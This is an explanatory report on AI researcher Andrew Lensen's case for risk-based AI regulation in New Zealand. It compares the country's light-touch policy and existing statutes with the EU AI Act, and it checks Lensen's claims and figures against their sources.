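# Andrew Lensen's case for AI regulation in New Zealand

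## Who Andrew Lensen is and what risk-based AI regulation means

Andrew Lensen, a senior lecturer in artificial intelligence at Victoria University of Wellington, argues that New Zealand needs its own rules for AI and is falling behind countries that already have them. He has made this case in articles and interviews since 2023. He favours risk-based regulation, in which the rules are stricter for uses of AI that could do more harm.

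### Lensen's work and his declared interest

Lensen is a computer scientist who builds and teaches AI, the technology he wants the state to regulate. He completed his doctorate in 2019 at Victoria University of Wellington, where he now teaches, and has directed its AI programme since October 2024. His staff profile, *Dr Andrew Lensen*, lists a core interest in explainable AI, which covers methods that let people see why a system produced a particular output. He also works with ecologists, flood modellers and researchers who study legal decision-making. The university lists him as teaching introductory AI and a course on the technology's applications and implications, and as supervising a project that uses facial recognition on kākā, a native parrot.

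In 2026, his public commentary won him one of two Critic and Conscience of Society Awards, which reward academics for speaking out on matters of public importance. Several politicians have said his work informed their thinking on AI policy, according to Universities New Zealand's *Debating the future of AI and entrepreneurship wins academics Critic and Conscience* (2026), which does not name them.

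He also has a commercial interest. Since January 2025 he and Chris McGavin have co-directed LensenMcGavin AI, a "responsible AI" consultancy. Lensen declared the directorship in Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation*, a set of expert comments on a 2025 open letter that he and McGavin helped to write. McGavin gave his directorship as his job title there but declared no conflicts of interest. New legal duties would probably bring the firm work, which is a reason to check Lensen's evidence. But the firm cannot be the source of his view, because he was calling for rules before it existed.

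### What New Zealand has in place of an AI law

New Zealand has no AI-specific legislation, as the Bell Gully lawyers Massey and Ferrier (2026) confirm in *AI Regulation*. Since 2024 the government has followed what it calls a light-touch approach, relying on existing law and voluntary guidance. The existing law is technology-neutral, meaning it applies to conduct whatever tool is used. An employer who discriminates using software breaks the same law as one who discriminates without it. Most of the relevant law is in three statutes.

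The Privacy Act 2020 governs how public and private organisations collect, store, use and share information about identifiable people, including through AI systems. Its duties apply from the moment of collection, so in principle the Act works before harm occurs, but enforcement tends to come later. A person who thinks an organisation has mishandled their data complains to the organisation, then to the Privacy Commissioner, who may investigate and try to settle the matter. If that fails, the case can go to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, which can award damages of up to $350,000, as Consumer NZ explains.

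The Commissioner can also issue a compliance notice, which orders an organisation to fix a breach. Under the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Compliance notice guidelines*, the Commissioner must first give the organisation written notice and a reasonable chance to comment. The Reserve Bank, the country's central bank, received the first compliance notice in September 2021, after a cyberattack exposed weak security in December 2020, according to Bell Gully's *Privacy Commissioner issues first "Compliance Notice"* (2021).

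The Commissioner lacks a serious power to fine. Financial penalties are capped at NZ$10,000 and exist for only a few offences, such as failing to report a serious breach, according to *Calls to strengthen New Zealand's Privacy Act grow*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Enforcement powers* also lists impersonating someone to get their personal information as an offence. There is no civil penalty for a serious breach itself. In the Office's *Privacy Act 2020 turns 5*, the Commissioner contrasted this with multimillion-dollar penalties in Australia and asked for "significant fines, and real consequences". Tribunal damages can be far larger than the fines, but an injured person has to notice the breach and see a case through.

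The Human Rights Act 1993 forbids discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, age and disability, in areas that include employment, housing and the supply of goods and services. It also covers indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts one of those groups at a disadvantage. A biased algorithm would usually discriminate in this way. Complaints go to the Human Rights Commission, which offers mediation, and can then go to the same tribunal that hears privacy cases. The Act doesn't require anyone to test a system for bias before using it, so in practice the prohibition is enforced through complaints after the event.

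The Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015 deals with messages, posts and images that cause serious emotional distress. Netsafe, an online-safety non-profit, receives complaints and tries to resolve them. The District Court can order a person to take material down, and the police can prosecute someone who posts with intent to cause harm. These steps all come after publication. Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury and another author of the open letter, told the Science Media Centre that the Act can address some abusive content "after the fact" but is poorly suited to tools that automate abuse or spread it across hundreds of accounts. She also sees a gap in the criminal law. The offence of intimate visual recording requires the victim to have been in a place with a reasonable expectation of privacy, and a deepfake (a realistic fabricated image, recording or video)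 doesn't meet that requirement because the scene never happened. This is her interpretation, not a court ruling, but it shows how a law that is technology-neutral in principle can still assume that someone used a camera.

Voluntary guidance is the part of the system most plainly meant to act before harm occurs. In May 2026, the Ministry for Regulation published *Responsible AI in Action* for the agencies that enforce other laws. Its principles are strong foundations, human oversight, transparency and fairness. The Privacy Commissioner has issued guidance on how the privacy principles apply to AI and automated decisions. Ignoring guidance is not itself an offence, so an organisation that does so risks a penalty only if it also breaks one of the statutes. Massey and Ferrier add that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has begun to review whether administrative law can deal with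 algorithmic decisions by public bodies.

A system that runs on complaints is weak because it depends on people knowing they have something to complain about. A job applicant may never learn that a program screened them out. In the 2024 commentary *Reining in AI*, the legal scholar Nessa Lynch listed this among New Zealand's "significant gaps", along with weak penalties and an outdated law on state surveillance.

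### The EU AI Act, tier by tier

Risk-based regulation, as McGavin explained it in the 2025 comments, places few requirements on a spell checker and many on a facial recognition tool. The New Zealand government also uses the phrase, but with a different meaning. In a July 2024 paper quoted beside a *New Zealand Herald* column by Lensen, Cabinet promised a "light-touch, proportionate and risk-based approach", by which it meant stepping in only to unlock innovation or address acute risks. Lensen means binding rules that tighten in steps as the risk rises, and he usually refers to the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024.

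The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text with the EU's July 2026 changes. Most duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person using a system for anything other than private purposes. The Act also covers foreign providers who sell into the EU, and foreign companies whose systems produce output for use there. An Auckland firm that sold a recruitment tool to German employers would be a provider, and the employers would be deployers. The Act exempts military and national security uses, and systems built solely for scientific research.

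**Banned practices.** Article 5 prohibits ten practices. Eight of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025, the date in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator. They cover:

- manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to the same effect;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated penalties;
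- predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling alone;
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting people by biometric data to deduce traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation;
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places.

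The ban on live identification has wide exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes. They normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Lynch warned that the EU might make the technology look acceptable by spelling out when it is justified, and so encourage its spread.

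The EU added the other two bans in July 2026, and they apply from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material and systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. The recitals to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), give the spread of "nudification" apps as the reason. A provider breaks the law by selling a system made to generate such images, or by selling, without reasonable safeguards, a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatably produces them. A user breaks it only by using a system to generate them. Mudgway was worried about the same abuse. The EU rule applies to the tool, whereas New Zealand's Harmful Digital Communications Act applies to what someone posts.

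**High-risk systems.** High-risk systems have sensitive uses, and the Act allows them only if set duties are met. Some are safety components in products that EU safety law already covers. The rest come from eight areas in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Listed uses include filtering job applications, scoring borrowers' creditworthiness, assessing eligibility for welfare benefits, watching students for cheating in exams and ranking emergency calls. A listed system can avoid the high-risk label if it does not materially influence a decision, but one that profiles individuals never can, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *High-risk AI systems*.

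The recruitment tool shows how the duties are divided, though the EU has postponed the deadline for such systems to December 2027. Before selling it, the Auckland provider will have to set up a risk management process for the tool's whole life, train it on data that meet quality criteria, and write technical documentation. Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* summarises these requirements. The provider must also pass a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system complies. Lynch compares the whole scheme to product safety law, and the comparison is close at this stage because the checks come before the sale.

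The German employer then has its own duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* lists. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the tool, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must alert the provider and the authorities and stop using it. According to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, a rejected applicant can demand a clear explanation of the system's role, and anyone who suspects an infringement can complain to the national authority. In New Zealand, the applicant could use the Privacy Act to request the personal information the employer holds, but would first have to suspect that a request was worth making.

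The main requirement for chatbots and generated content is disclosure. Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. They must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that other software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must disclose it, though the duty is lighter for satire and art. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. A chatbot that interviews job candidates could be subject to both these duties and those for high-risk systems.

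The **minimal risk** tier covers everything else, including spam filters and video games. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence*, most AI systems pose no risk and are not regulated by the Act. A small exception is Article 4, under which providers and deployers of AI systems in general have a duty to support their staff's understanding of AI. The EU softened this duty in July 2026.

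The maximum fines follow the same gradient:

| Breach | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Failing in high-risk or transparency duties | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities false or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €70 million for a banned practice, and one with a turnover of €2 million up to €140,000. When setting a fine, authorities must weigh the gravity of the breach, the intent behind it and the harm done. Separate rules and fines apply to the makers of general-purpose models. Even the small company's maximum of €140,000 is many times the NZ$10,000 maximum fine under New Zealand's Privacy Act,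 although the two laws apply to different conduct.

Lensen does not want New Zealand to copy all of this. In the 2025 comments he called the EU's framework, alongside Australia's work, "a good starting point", but said New Zealand does not need "something so complex". He bases this on the country's position as a buyer of AI. He said in *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026) that New Zealand cannot compete to build very large models and would do better as a nation of "critical and responsible adopters". On that view, the duties on deployers matter more to New Zealand than they might to a country with large AI developers.

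### Te Tiriti and Māori data sovereignty

One part of the New Zealand debate, Māori data sovereignty, has no European model. It is the principle that Māori should govern data about Māori people, language and resources. It draws on Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the Treaty of Waitangi, an 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown that still affects government policy. The treaty's Māori text promised the chiefs *tino rangatiratanga*, or full authority, over their lands, villages and *taonga* (treasured things), and many Māori scholars count data among the taonga. AI makes the issue more pressing because developers train systems on large collections of text, speech and images, often without asking the communities they came from.

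McGavin argued in 2025 that any New Zealand law should give "ample weight" to both and should not copy another country's. Kevin Shedlock, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington with Ngāpuhi, Ngāti Porou and Whakatōhea affiliations, signed the open letter. Shedlock told the Science Media Centre that AI could generate false accounts of Te Tiriti or deepfakes of Māori leaders. Public agencies could also rely on systems with biased image scanning or incomplete health records, built by developers who know little about how tribes make decisions. Shedlock described these as risks and cited no documented cases. To address them, Shedlock proposed a system of governance in which Māori take part as a Treaty partner.

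Risk tiers would not by themselves provide Māori data sovereignty, which is a claim to collective authority over data, including whether anyone may use it at all. A bias test might catch a welfare algorithm that treats Māori applicants unfairly, and the EU's right to an explanation would help a person the algorithm turned down. But a tribe could object to a language model trained on its recordings even if the model harmed no individual and fell into the lowest risk tier.

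## 2023 and 2024: the first call for rules and the government's answer

Lensen made his case publicly during the campaign for the October 2023 election, when Labour was in government and National was the main opposition party. In a September story by the public broadcaster RNZ, *Political parties must outline AI strategy, regulation* (2023), he said that "regulation is necessary" because companies, and even government, would otherwise use people's data however suited them best. He wanted a modernised Privacy Act and asked whether people should be able to opt out of companies using their data in AI models.

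Craig Young, chief executive of the Tech Users Association of New Zealand, also wanted the next government to act quickly. But he told RNZ that rules for such a fast-moving technology go out of date and can stifle innovation, and that stronger privacy and digital identity laws would work better. He and Lensen mostly agreed on privacy law but differed over whether AI needed its own rules.

### The October 2023 article

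Lensen set out a fuller argument in October in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Victoria University of Wellington (2023) republished the article. It opens with an election debate in which Labour leader Chris Hipkins said AI was "potentially" a threat to humanity and National leader Christopher Luxon said "there are good and bad parts". On a possible tax on AI to support workers who lose their jobs to it, Hipkins was "not sure how to do that", and Luxon thought the country was a long way from needing one.

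The parties' written policies were thin too. Labour's 74-page manifesto mentioned AI twice and promised affected workers a "just transition" without describing it. National promised a minister of technology who would ensure that AI was used "safely and ethically", but did not explain how. The Greens had principles for digital technology in general but nothing specific on AI, and Lensen found no readily available technology policy from any other party. Robins (2023) made the same complaint on behalf of the Brainbox Institute in *AI is too important to ignore this election*.

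The complaint is more accurate about the campaign than about the government at the time. On 24 July 2023 Labour's Cabinet had told the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) and other agencies to report by early 2024 on a joint AI work programme, according to the minute in MBIE's *Additional Item* (2023). Lensen did not mention this, and the only sign of progress he cited was an article on AI regulation from the office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Adviser.

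He then listed the harms he expected, starting with harm to jobs, the only one for which he gave figures. He warned that human-like bots would worsen the misinformation and political polarisation that social media had already fed, and that foreign interests could use AI to manipulate New Zealand politics. In health, government and employment, AI could reinforce existing prejudice. He thought this risk was greater in New Zealand because developers train their models on Westernised data, so the models do not reflect *tikanga* (Māori custom) or Māori data sovereignty. He added that systems that default to English put minority languages at risk.

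Lensen wrote that the public service was already using AI for tasks from scheduling hospital beds to helping decide whether to release an offender from prison, while New Zealand's lawmakers were falling behind those abroad. He pointed to the EU's AI Act (then still a bill), a voluntary code in Canada, and state laws and Senate hearings in the United States.

He asked for less than the list of harms might suggest. He wanted privacy law to recognise data as a *taonga* and to require informed consent before anyone used it to train or run AI. The consent requirement went further than the opt-out he had suggested in September, which would have let companies use a person's data until that person objected. He also wanted well-resourced specialist police to investigate deepfakes used for identity theft and revenge porn.

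Third, he called for rules on which decisions people may hand over to AI. As examples, he asked whether the government should automate decisions on benefit eligibility and whether the justice system should use AI for low-level sentencing, but he answered neither question. Beyond regulation, he also called for a national AI strategy, investment in the workforce and support for Māori-driven AI research.

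Lensen described the EU's risk tiers but did not propose that New Zealand copy them. Parliament could have met most of his requests by amending existing statutes and giving the police more money.

### What his figures measured

Lensen wrote that 63% of New Zealanders were nervous about AI and that only 35% understood where it was in use. Both numbers match Ipsos' *Global Views on AI*, although the first question was about products and services that use AI, not AI in general. The global average for that question was 52%. Ipsos interviewed 1,004 New Zealanders under 75 online between 26 May and 9 June 2023 (Ipsos, 2024), so the sample left out older people and those without internet access.

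People can be nervous about AI without wanting it regulated. Ipsos's researcher attributed the result to "a likely fear of the 'unknown'", which would justify education as much as law. Later results make that explanation less convincing. In Ipsos's *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the share who knew which products use AI had risen to 44%, yet 65% were still nervous. Another 2023 result, that only 43% trusted AI-using companies to protect their personal data, would have served Lensen better because it bears directly on his request for stronger privacy law.

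Lensen's statement that the United States lost 4,000 jobs to AI in May 2023 comes from figures by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and counts the cuts that employers announce. Shin (2023), in *The A.I. job culling has already begun*, reported the exact figure as 3,900, all in the technology industry. That was the first month in which AI appeared among the reasons for job cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May 2023 Layoffs Jump on Tech, Retail, Auto* (2023) put all announced cuts that month at 80,089, so AI accounted for just under 5%.

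The count covers announced cuts, some of which may be years away. CME Group (2026) advises caution with it for a similar reason. The count also relies on the reasons employers give, and a company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or not mention AI when it was the cause. The figure therefore showed that some employers had begun to cite AI for job cuts, which is a weaker claim than Lensen's "lost to AI".

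Since then, AI's share of announced job cuts has grown, which supports his case. Employers attributed 142,393 announced cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). But Blumenfeld (2026) noted in *Challenger Report* that announced cuts from all causes were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025.

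Lensen got the third figure wrong. Citing the consulting firm McKinsey, he wrote that 12 million American workers would need to switch jobs by 2030 "as a consequence of generative AI". McKinsey Global Institute's *Generative AI and the future of work in America* estimates that 11.8 million workers in shrinking occupations may need to move into different lines of work, but it attributes this to automation of every kind, federal spending on infrastructure and clean energy, and long-term trends such as ageing and online shopping. It estimates that automation could take over 21.5% of working hours by 2030 without generative AI and 29.5% with it, which means much of the expected change did not depend on generative AI.

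They also wrote that they did not conclude from their research that generative AI would wipe out jobs, though they could not rule out short-term losses. A year later, McKinsey (2024) described almost 12 million moves between occupations in the United States as in line with the pre-pandemic norm. Lensen had used the job figures to answer Luxon's remark that an AI tax was a long way off, but they were a poor answer, and neither figure was about New Zealand.

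### Canada and the United States since 2023

Canada has turned out to be a weak example of a country moving ahead. Lensen cited its code of conduct for developers of generative AI, a set of six principles that was voluntary and so no stricter in kind than the guidance New Zealand later adopted. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have been a better comparison, because it would have been binding. It was part of a larger bill, C-27, which had passed its second reading in April 2023, according to MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*. The bill lapsed without becoming law when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025, as DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025) explains.

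Federal regulators there now rely on existing privacy, human rights, consumer and competition law, together with the voluntary code, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). This is close to New Zealand's light-touch approach. The main difference is that a binding directive governs automated decisions by federal institutions, which partly overlaps with Lensen's question about benefits.

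Canada has started acting on AI policy again. It released a national strategy on 4 June 2026 whose first aim is to protect Canadians from AI-related risks (Promislow, Burns and colleagues, 2026, *Canada's AI for All Strategy*). The government introduced a long-awaited privacy bill the same month (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*).

Lensen's comparison with the United States has held up only in part. States have continued to legislate on AI, though Lensen named no particular state law. The Senate hearings have not led to a general federal AI law. President Biden used his own authority to order large technology firms to share their safety test results, a step that the *New Zealand Herald* listed beside Lensen's 2024 column. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Ipsos wrote in June 2026 that the Trump administration's stated policy had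 been not to regulate AI at all, but that this might be changing to a "very hands-on approach".

### Judith Collins's Cabinet paper

A National-led government took office after the election, and Judith Collins became the minister responsible for AI. RNZ reported that in 2023, as National's technology spokesperson, she had indicated the party would consider some form of legislation to deal with the risks. By February 2024 her position was "There will be no extra regulation at this stage", a statement to the *Herald* that Tom Barraclough quoted in a presentation. She was enthusiastic about using AI. In RNZ's *AI for school tutoring, instant medical analysis part of NZ's future* (2024), she proposed AI tutors for children and AI assessment of mammograms, and said she drafted speeches with ChatGPT.

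Her full reasoning is in MBIE's *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the paper she took to Cabinet's economic policy committee. The committee agreed to it on 26 June 2024 and the ministry published it on 25 July.

Collins expected AI to raise productivity around the world and thought New Zealand was behind its peers in using it. In a 2023 survey of 200 senior business leaders by the IT company Datacom, 49% had not yet taken up AI or did not plan to. She blamed the slow adoption on public mistrust, a lack of skills and strategy, poor access to data, cost, and uncertainty about future rules. She thought the government could reduce that uncertainty straight away by declaring its support for AI and promising to regulate lightly, which would reassure businesses enough to invest.

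She then argued that technology-neutral laws on privacy, consumer protection and human rights already provide "some guardrails", and that the government can update them if a problem appears. A law aimed at AI itself would be harder to get right, she said, because the technology has so many uses. Rules based on "predicted uses" or "speculated harms" could cover too much and hold back productivity.

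She therefore wanted new rules only to unlock innovation or address acute risks, and even then preferred existing mechanisms to a standalone AI Act. Her alternatives were voluntary guidance, industry codes, technical standards and audit requirements. The AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which are not legally enforceable, would provide general direction. New Zealand would be a "fast follower" of international norms.

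This left room for regulation, but Collins did not define an acute risk, so the paper did not make clear what would trigger regulation. She accepted that the Crown "may have" Te Tiriti obligations arising from AI. After meeting the Data Iwi Leaders' Group, which represents tribes on data matters, she wrote that the danger for Māori seemed to be missing out on better services. Lensen had been more worried about what AI would do with Māori data and language.

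The evidence on uncertainty is the weakest part of her case. She cited a 2021 survey by the data company Qrious in which only 28% of businesses felt they had a good understanding of AI's legal and ethical implications. That survey predated ChatGPT and measured understanding rather than fear of future rules. She also cited a survey by the accounting-software company Xero in which 78% of small businesses in New Zealand were concerned that AI was outpacing regulation, but those businesses could just as well have wanted more rules.

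A promise of light regulation also doesn't make clear how current law applies to a company. The law firm Duncan Cotterill's *New Zealand's Regulatory Approach to AI and Steps NZ Businesses Should Take* calls how current law applies "unclear and untested". Technology's Legal Edge, a blog from the law firm DLA Piper, was more positive and supported the light-touch approach.

The Privacy Commissioner agreed with Collins that New Zealand did not yet need an AI-specific law. But he said that organisations were already making decisions about AI without clear guidance, which was feeding public concern. He feared that the work programme would take too long and wanted quick progress on how existing law applied, partly to find out whether it needed strengthening. According to the minute that MBIE released with the paper, the committee noted his concerns and decided only that agencies "may consider"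 the question. Collins was to bring back a programme by September 2024, several months after the date Labour's Cabinet had set for a report on its own version.

### Lensen's reply

Lensen answered in the *Herald*. The retired judge David Harvey (2024) summarised Lensen's argument before disagreeing with it in *Law & society*, a column for the *New Zealand Listener*. According to Harvey, Lensen wrote that the government's approach ignored data privacy, political polarisation and unequal delivery of services, and that these problems would escalate without oversight through legislation.

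Collins named privacy law as one of the guardrails, mentioned election interference as a cross-border issue, and expected agencies to analyse AI's effects on different population groups, so "ignored" is too strong. But she offered no new legal protection, and said the paper had "no immediate legislative implications". She accepted in principle that the government could update existing statutes, and Lensen's 2023 requests were largely for updates of that kind, so they disagreed mainly about timing. Lensen wanted Parliament to act on foreseeable harms, while Collins wanted to wait until a risk was acute.

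Lensen and Collins also drew opposite lessons from the same public fears. Lensen cited a 2023 finding that 72% of New Zealanders were very or extremely concerned about unregulated AI, and asked why the government was not listening. The number matches Figure.NZ's *Concerns about artificial intelligence (AI) among people in New Zealand*, which also gives 72% for malicious use and 66% for unintended harm. Collins had cited the same three worries in her paper, from a survey by the research company Verian, but she treated them as mistrust that was holding back a useful technology. Lensen's reading is closer to what people told the pollsters, because a lack of regulation was one of their two most common worries. This doesn't show that they wanted any particular law, and the government might have reassured some of them by making existing protections work visibly better.

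Harvey objected that good AI rules are hard to design while the technology keeps changing. Uniform standards might not suit AI's many uses, and compliance might burden developers and users with cost and delay. He opposed "overactive government interference in areas where the risks are not clearly identified" and preferred a light, adaptable approach that relied partly on self-regulation. He gave no example of an AI law that had caused these problems, and the EU's Act was only weeks old. His argument is stronger against a broad law covering every use of AI than against the limits Lensen had raised in 2023. Automated benefit decisions and sentencing are specific state uses of AI, and a rule for either would leave private developers largely unaffected.

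## 2025: the national AI strategy and the open letter

In July 2025 the government turned the light-touch policy of its 2024 Cabinet paper into a national AI strategy. New Zealand had been the only OECD country without one, as Shane Reti, the minister of science, innovation and technology, wrote in the foreword to MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Reti told companies to "invest with confidence in AI".

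### What the strategy contains

The strategy is mostly about using AI, since building a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Officials want New Zealand firms to adapt other companies' models to local work such as farming and health care. Using an estimate from Microsoft, which sells generative AI, Reti wrote that the technology could add $76 billion to the economy by 2038, over 15% of GDP.

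Much of the document pairs a barrier to adoption with a government response:

| Barrier | Response |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about how the law applies | A commitment to stable, light-touch policy |
| Perceived complexity, ethics and risk | Voluntary guidance for businesses |
| Poor understanding of what AI is worth | Publication of the strategy itself |
| Lack of skills | University courses, training subsidies and business mentoring |

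Like the Cabinet paper, the strategy relies on the OECD's AI principles and on existing laws, which the government can update when needed.

The case for urgency rests on surveys of businesses. Datacom found that 67% of larger firms used some form of AI in 2024, up from 48% a year earlier. Small firms were far behind. In a survey for the telecoms company Spark, 68% of small and medium-sized businesses had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI. MBIE compared this with the 38% in Australia that were not planning to adopt it, but the New Zealand and Australian surveys used different wording, so the comparison is only rough.

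The 42-page companion document, *Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses*, covers topics including cybersecurity, privacy and intellectual property. Lensen found useful material in it on detecting bias, measuring a model's accuracy and keeping people in charge, but the guidance is voluntary.

### Lensen's critique

Lensen responded the same month in The Conversation with *New AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'*. The government had promised to reduce barriers, but he replied that "there aren't many barriers to begin with". The strategy supports him on this, because although Reti promised to remove unwanted barriers in legislation, the document does not identify any law that stops a company from using AI. The legal barrier it describes is that "some businesses perceive uncertainty".

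He was also largely right that there was no new money to help companies build on AI. The funding listed in the strategy includes $213 million for tuition and training subsidies, but that was general education funding from that year's Budget. Another $71 million was for a research platform in fields such as superconductors and magnets. Collin Bjork, a communication lecturer at Massey University, made the same complaint, calling the announcement "a bit of a 'nothing burger'" in the Science Media Centre's *NZ's first national AI strategy released*.

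Lensen overstated his next point, that the strategy was "essentially silent" on the risks he listed, which included biased systems, sexual deepfakes, lost creative work and the use of AI to mislead voters. The strategy does not discuss deepfakes or elections, but it mentions bias as an ethical concern for businesses and notes the creative sector's worries about data scraping. It creates no new duty to deal with them. It also says that media coverage "often emphasises dystopian scenarios", which makes public worry sound like another obstacle to adoption.

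Lensen is literally correct that the strategy never mentions Te Tiriti o Waitangi. But Karaitiana Taiuru (Ngāi Tahu, Ngāti Kahungunu, Ngāti Toa), an AI governance specialist who chairs the AI Forum's Māori advisory group, counted "tens of references" to Māori, Māori data and *tikanga* in the documents, and thought that together they gave Māori "fair and representative consideration". One case study acknowledges that developers may train models on Māori cultural knowledge without consent, and says the Ministry of Māori Development is "exploring ways" to prevent misappropriation.

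Taiuru added that other laws protect Māori whether or not a strategy repeats them, citing the treaty clause in the Data and Statistics Act 2022, which guides the national statistics agency. Lensen asked what would make a hospital check that an American health care system works for New Zealand's population before using it. That question is harder to answer by pointing to other laws, because a treaty clause for the statistics agency would not require hospitals to do this.

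Adrian Clark, who teaches product design at the University of Canterbury, did not share Lensen's overall verdict. He called the focus on adoption "sensible", but he too wanted more detail on ethics and on the replacement of workers.

### The EU as a model

In 2023 Lensen described the EU's risk tiers without asking New Zealand to adopt them. In 2025 he called them "a mature approach New Zealand might emulate" and said they would not hold back productivity much unless a company was doing something risky.

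His summary of the AI Act was right in outline, but he made two mistakes about the top tier. One was his claim that the Act bans "AI hacking". The text of Article 5 on artificialintelligenceact.eu contains no such ban, and the EU did not add one in 2026. The closest ban covers manipulative techniques for influencing people, not breaking into computers. Hacking can still be illegal under other laws, which Article 5 leaves in force.

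He also wrote that the Act bans social scoring outright, when it bans only scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated penalties.

Lensen wrote that the EU "has stood fast against lobbying to delay" the AI Act. Four months later, on 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes that included a delay, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months later than first planned. The rules for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

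Late technical standards were another cause, besides lobbying. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that they missed that deadline and a second one in August. The first deadline had already passed when Lensen praised the EU's resolve. The law presumes that a company following the standards complies with it. Without them, each provider would have had to work out for itself what, for example, adequate human oversight means. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

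The delay left much of the Act in place. The original bans have applied since February 2025, and most other rules since August 2026. But a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action to enforce them. Critics who think the Act is too strict are also unhappy. Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels has only gained time.

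Because of the delay, no employer has yet had to comply with the duties in the high-risk tier, the tier Lensen most wants New Zealand to learn from. His prediction that those duties would do little harm to productivity is therefore untested, as is the opposite prediction.

### One job applicant, two countries

To see what those duties would change, suppose the Auckland company from the earlier example sells its recruitment tool to one employer in Hamburg and another in Wellington. Each employer receives 400 applications. The tool scores them all, and a recruiter reads the top 20. A woman who spent five years out of work raising children applies to both and ranks 310th each time.

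Under EU law the tool is high-risk, even with a recruiter in charge. In worked examples from the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help service, a ranking tool that recruiters may override still counts as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. Software that only schedules interviews or checks a professional licence is exempt, so an employer can automate much of the paperwork without taking on the duties for high-risk tools.

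Once the rules apply, the Auckland company will have to manage risks, check its data and complete paperwork before the tool is used. It must also design the tool so that people can oversee it, build in automatic record-keeping, meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity, and register it. The data check is the step most likely to help this applicant. If the company trained the tool on past hiring decisions, the check might reveal that the tool marks down career breaks, which would put many mothers at a disadvantage.

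Besides supervising the tool and telling the applicant about it, the Hamburg employer must make sure that any data it controls and feeds into the tool are relevant and sufficiently representative, according to the European Commission's text of Article 26.

After a rejection, she can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* limits this right to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Losing a job opportunity because of a biased score would probably qualify. Neither an explanation nor a complaint to the national authority gets her the job or a fresh decision, and she would have to rely on other laws for damages.

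The Wellington employer doesn't have to tell her that a program ranked her. If she suspects it, a Privacy Act request would probably reveal her score. She could then complain to the Human Rights Commission that the tool indirectly discriminates against women. To make that case she would need to know how the tool treated other applicants, and the employer has that information.

She would be better placed if the employer were a government agency. In *Politicians are happy to use AI. Are they willing to regulate it?* (The Spinoff, 2025), Lensen pointed out that the Official Information Act lets people find out about decisions made about them. He warned that this helps little if the agency used a system that cannot explain its output. He also cited the Bill of Rights Act's protection against discrimination. That Act binds public bodies, so she would need the Human Rights Act against a private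 company.

New Zealand's weakness here is more a lack of information than a lack of remedies. Requiring employers to disclose the tool and explain its part in a decision would close much of that gap without the EU's paperwork for providers, but it would not catch a biased tool before it rejected anyone.

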